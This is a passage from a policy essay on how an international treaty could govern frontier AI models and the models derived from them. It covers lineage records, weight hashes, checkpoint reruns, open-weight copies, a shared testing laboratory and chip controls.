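One part of the EU test would work badly in a treaty. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can fall out of the class when others overtake it. M would still be just as good at breaking into networks. Better defences might make that ability matter less, but governments would need to check that separately. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax limits on AI.

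The parties to a treaty are states, whereas the holder of a derived model is usually a company or an individual. In the MIRI draft, only a state can open a dispute. The draft also contains a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it gives the developer no procedure for proving otherwise. Under clause 4, holders would need a direct route to the inspectorate. Otherwise, the maker of C could clear its model only if its government agreed to take up the case.

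### Lineage records, hashes and fingerprints

Clauses 2 to 4 all require someone to establish descent. The simplest method is to require developers to declare it. A lineage record for F would list M as its parent, along with the training method, the compute used and the sources of the data, including any models that generated part of it. For a merge, the record would list every parent. Each new developer would add an entry to the record received with the model, so that the fifth developer in a chain could still measure the total change from M.

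Developers can tie a record to particular weights with a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files give the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer could therefore deposit hashes with an inspectorate without revealing any weights, and in a later dispute would have to produce weights that matched them. However, hashes can't show whether one model resembles another, so B's hash would look no more like M's than an unrelated model's would.

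The treaty could make a false training history harder to invent by requiring developers to deposit hashes of checkpoints throughout training. An inspector could then pick a stretch between two checkpoints, rerun it with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matched, allowing for small numerical differences. If one stretch in ten were false, 20 random reruns would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one.

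Random checks would often miss a single substitution, though, and one is enough to hide a parent model. A developer who secretly started from M would need to falsify only the record of the first stretch of training. Inspectors should therefore always rerun the beginning of training and check for sudden jumps in the weights between neighbouring checkpoints. For a distilled student, they would need to examine the training data instead, because the record of how its weights changed during training can be entirely accurate.

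The MIRI draft includes many of these measures. Developers would report their code and data before a run, and inspectors could request checkpoints and have the declared work rerun. But these measures would apply only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, so A would have no record unless the annex required one regardless of compute.

A developer could also make its record false by leaving out a run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check for data centres. An inspector would record hashes and times for all traffic entering and leaving, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This could reveal undeclared computing, but the proposal does not address whether the declared work is allowed. Such methods are still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cryptographic proof of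 compliance in training among the mechanisms that treaty proposals depend on but that nobody can yet supply to the standard governments would need.

The inspectorate could check the records by testing a sample of models whose records do not mention M against M's stored fingerprint. The treaty should treat a match only as grounds for inspecting the checkpoints, and impose penalties only if the inspection proves the records false.

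### Open copies and states without laboratories

If M is open-weight, clause 2 would make everyone who has downloaded M, or any model made from it, a holder of a listed item, including people in countries that never signed. Governments could not find most of these people, but they could act against companies that host or sell access to covered models, and could require websites to collect a lineage record with each upload. These measures would make derivatives harder to find and use, but would not remove them from private machines.

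If thousands of people hold the same derivative, clause 4 also shouldn't require each of them to prove that it is harmless. The inspectorate could publish the hashes of cleared models, and anyone could check a file against that list on an ordinary computer. Quantising a cleared model, which means rounding its weights, would change its hash, so the treaty should say that quantised copies are cleared too.

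Clause 3 would be particularly difficult for countries without AI laboratories, because it covers an untested derivative only if the derivative has had a great deal of further training. Clause 2 would be the easiest for them, since officials need only show that a system descends from a listed model. Clause 4 shifts the burden of testing to the holder, but a university in a poor country may be no better equipped to test a system than its government is.

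A shared laboratory would help. In the MIRI draft, a coalition body would test models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and governments would not get access to models they hadn't trained. The results would be used to decide whether to change the treaty's thresholds. A treaty with clause 4 could let the same laboratory clear individual models and pay for tests requested by holders who can't afford them. However, the draft gives the United States and China each a veto over the body's decisions, so other countries might doubt that the laboratory would clear their companies' models as readily as American or Chinese ones. The two countries would need to accept some limit on their control of it.

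States outside the treaty are a harder problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could prevent superintelligence without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is reasonable for F, whose further training would take 24 years on 16 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. But A's further training would take just over two days on the same chips. If M is open-weight, chip controls will not stop someone outside the coalition from making A or B.

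### Listing capabilities or controlling chips instead

A treaty could avoid relying on inherited status by listing a capability in its annex. The annex would cover any system that completed at least half of the hacking tasks, regardless of who made it or which model it came from, so nobody would have to trace its descent. In the example, this rule would classify every system correctly once testing was complete.

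Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but that nobody can predict these confidently before training. This is a strong objection to a capability rule for training runs, but a weaker one to a list of finished models, which inspectors can test. There are so many public models that testing them all would be difficult, but descent gives inspectors a reason to start with M's relatives. Descent also justifies caution about a relative that performs badly in a short test.

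Controlling hardware avoids the need to test a system's descent or capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Belfield, recommends compute thresholds partly because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Belfield would combine these thresholds with a secure-chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can count chips without deciding whether two models are the same, and new chips come from very few factories.

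But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, developers could match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP using about 4×10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than an annex of models.

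Hardware limits also work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as further training. A government that lists M for its hacking ability is already in that position. Limits on large clusters could still prevent F, but not A, B, D or E.
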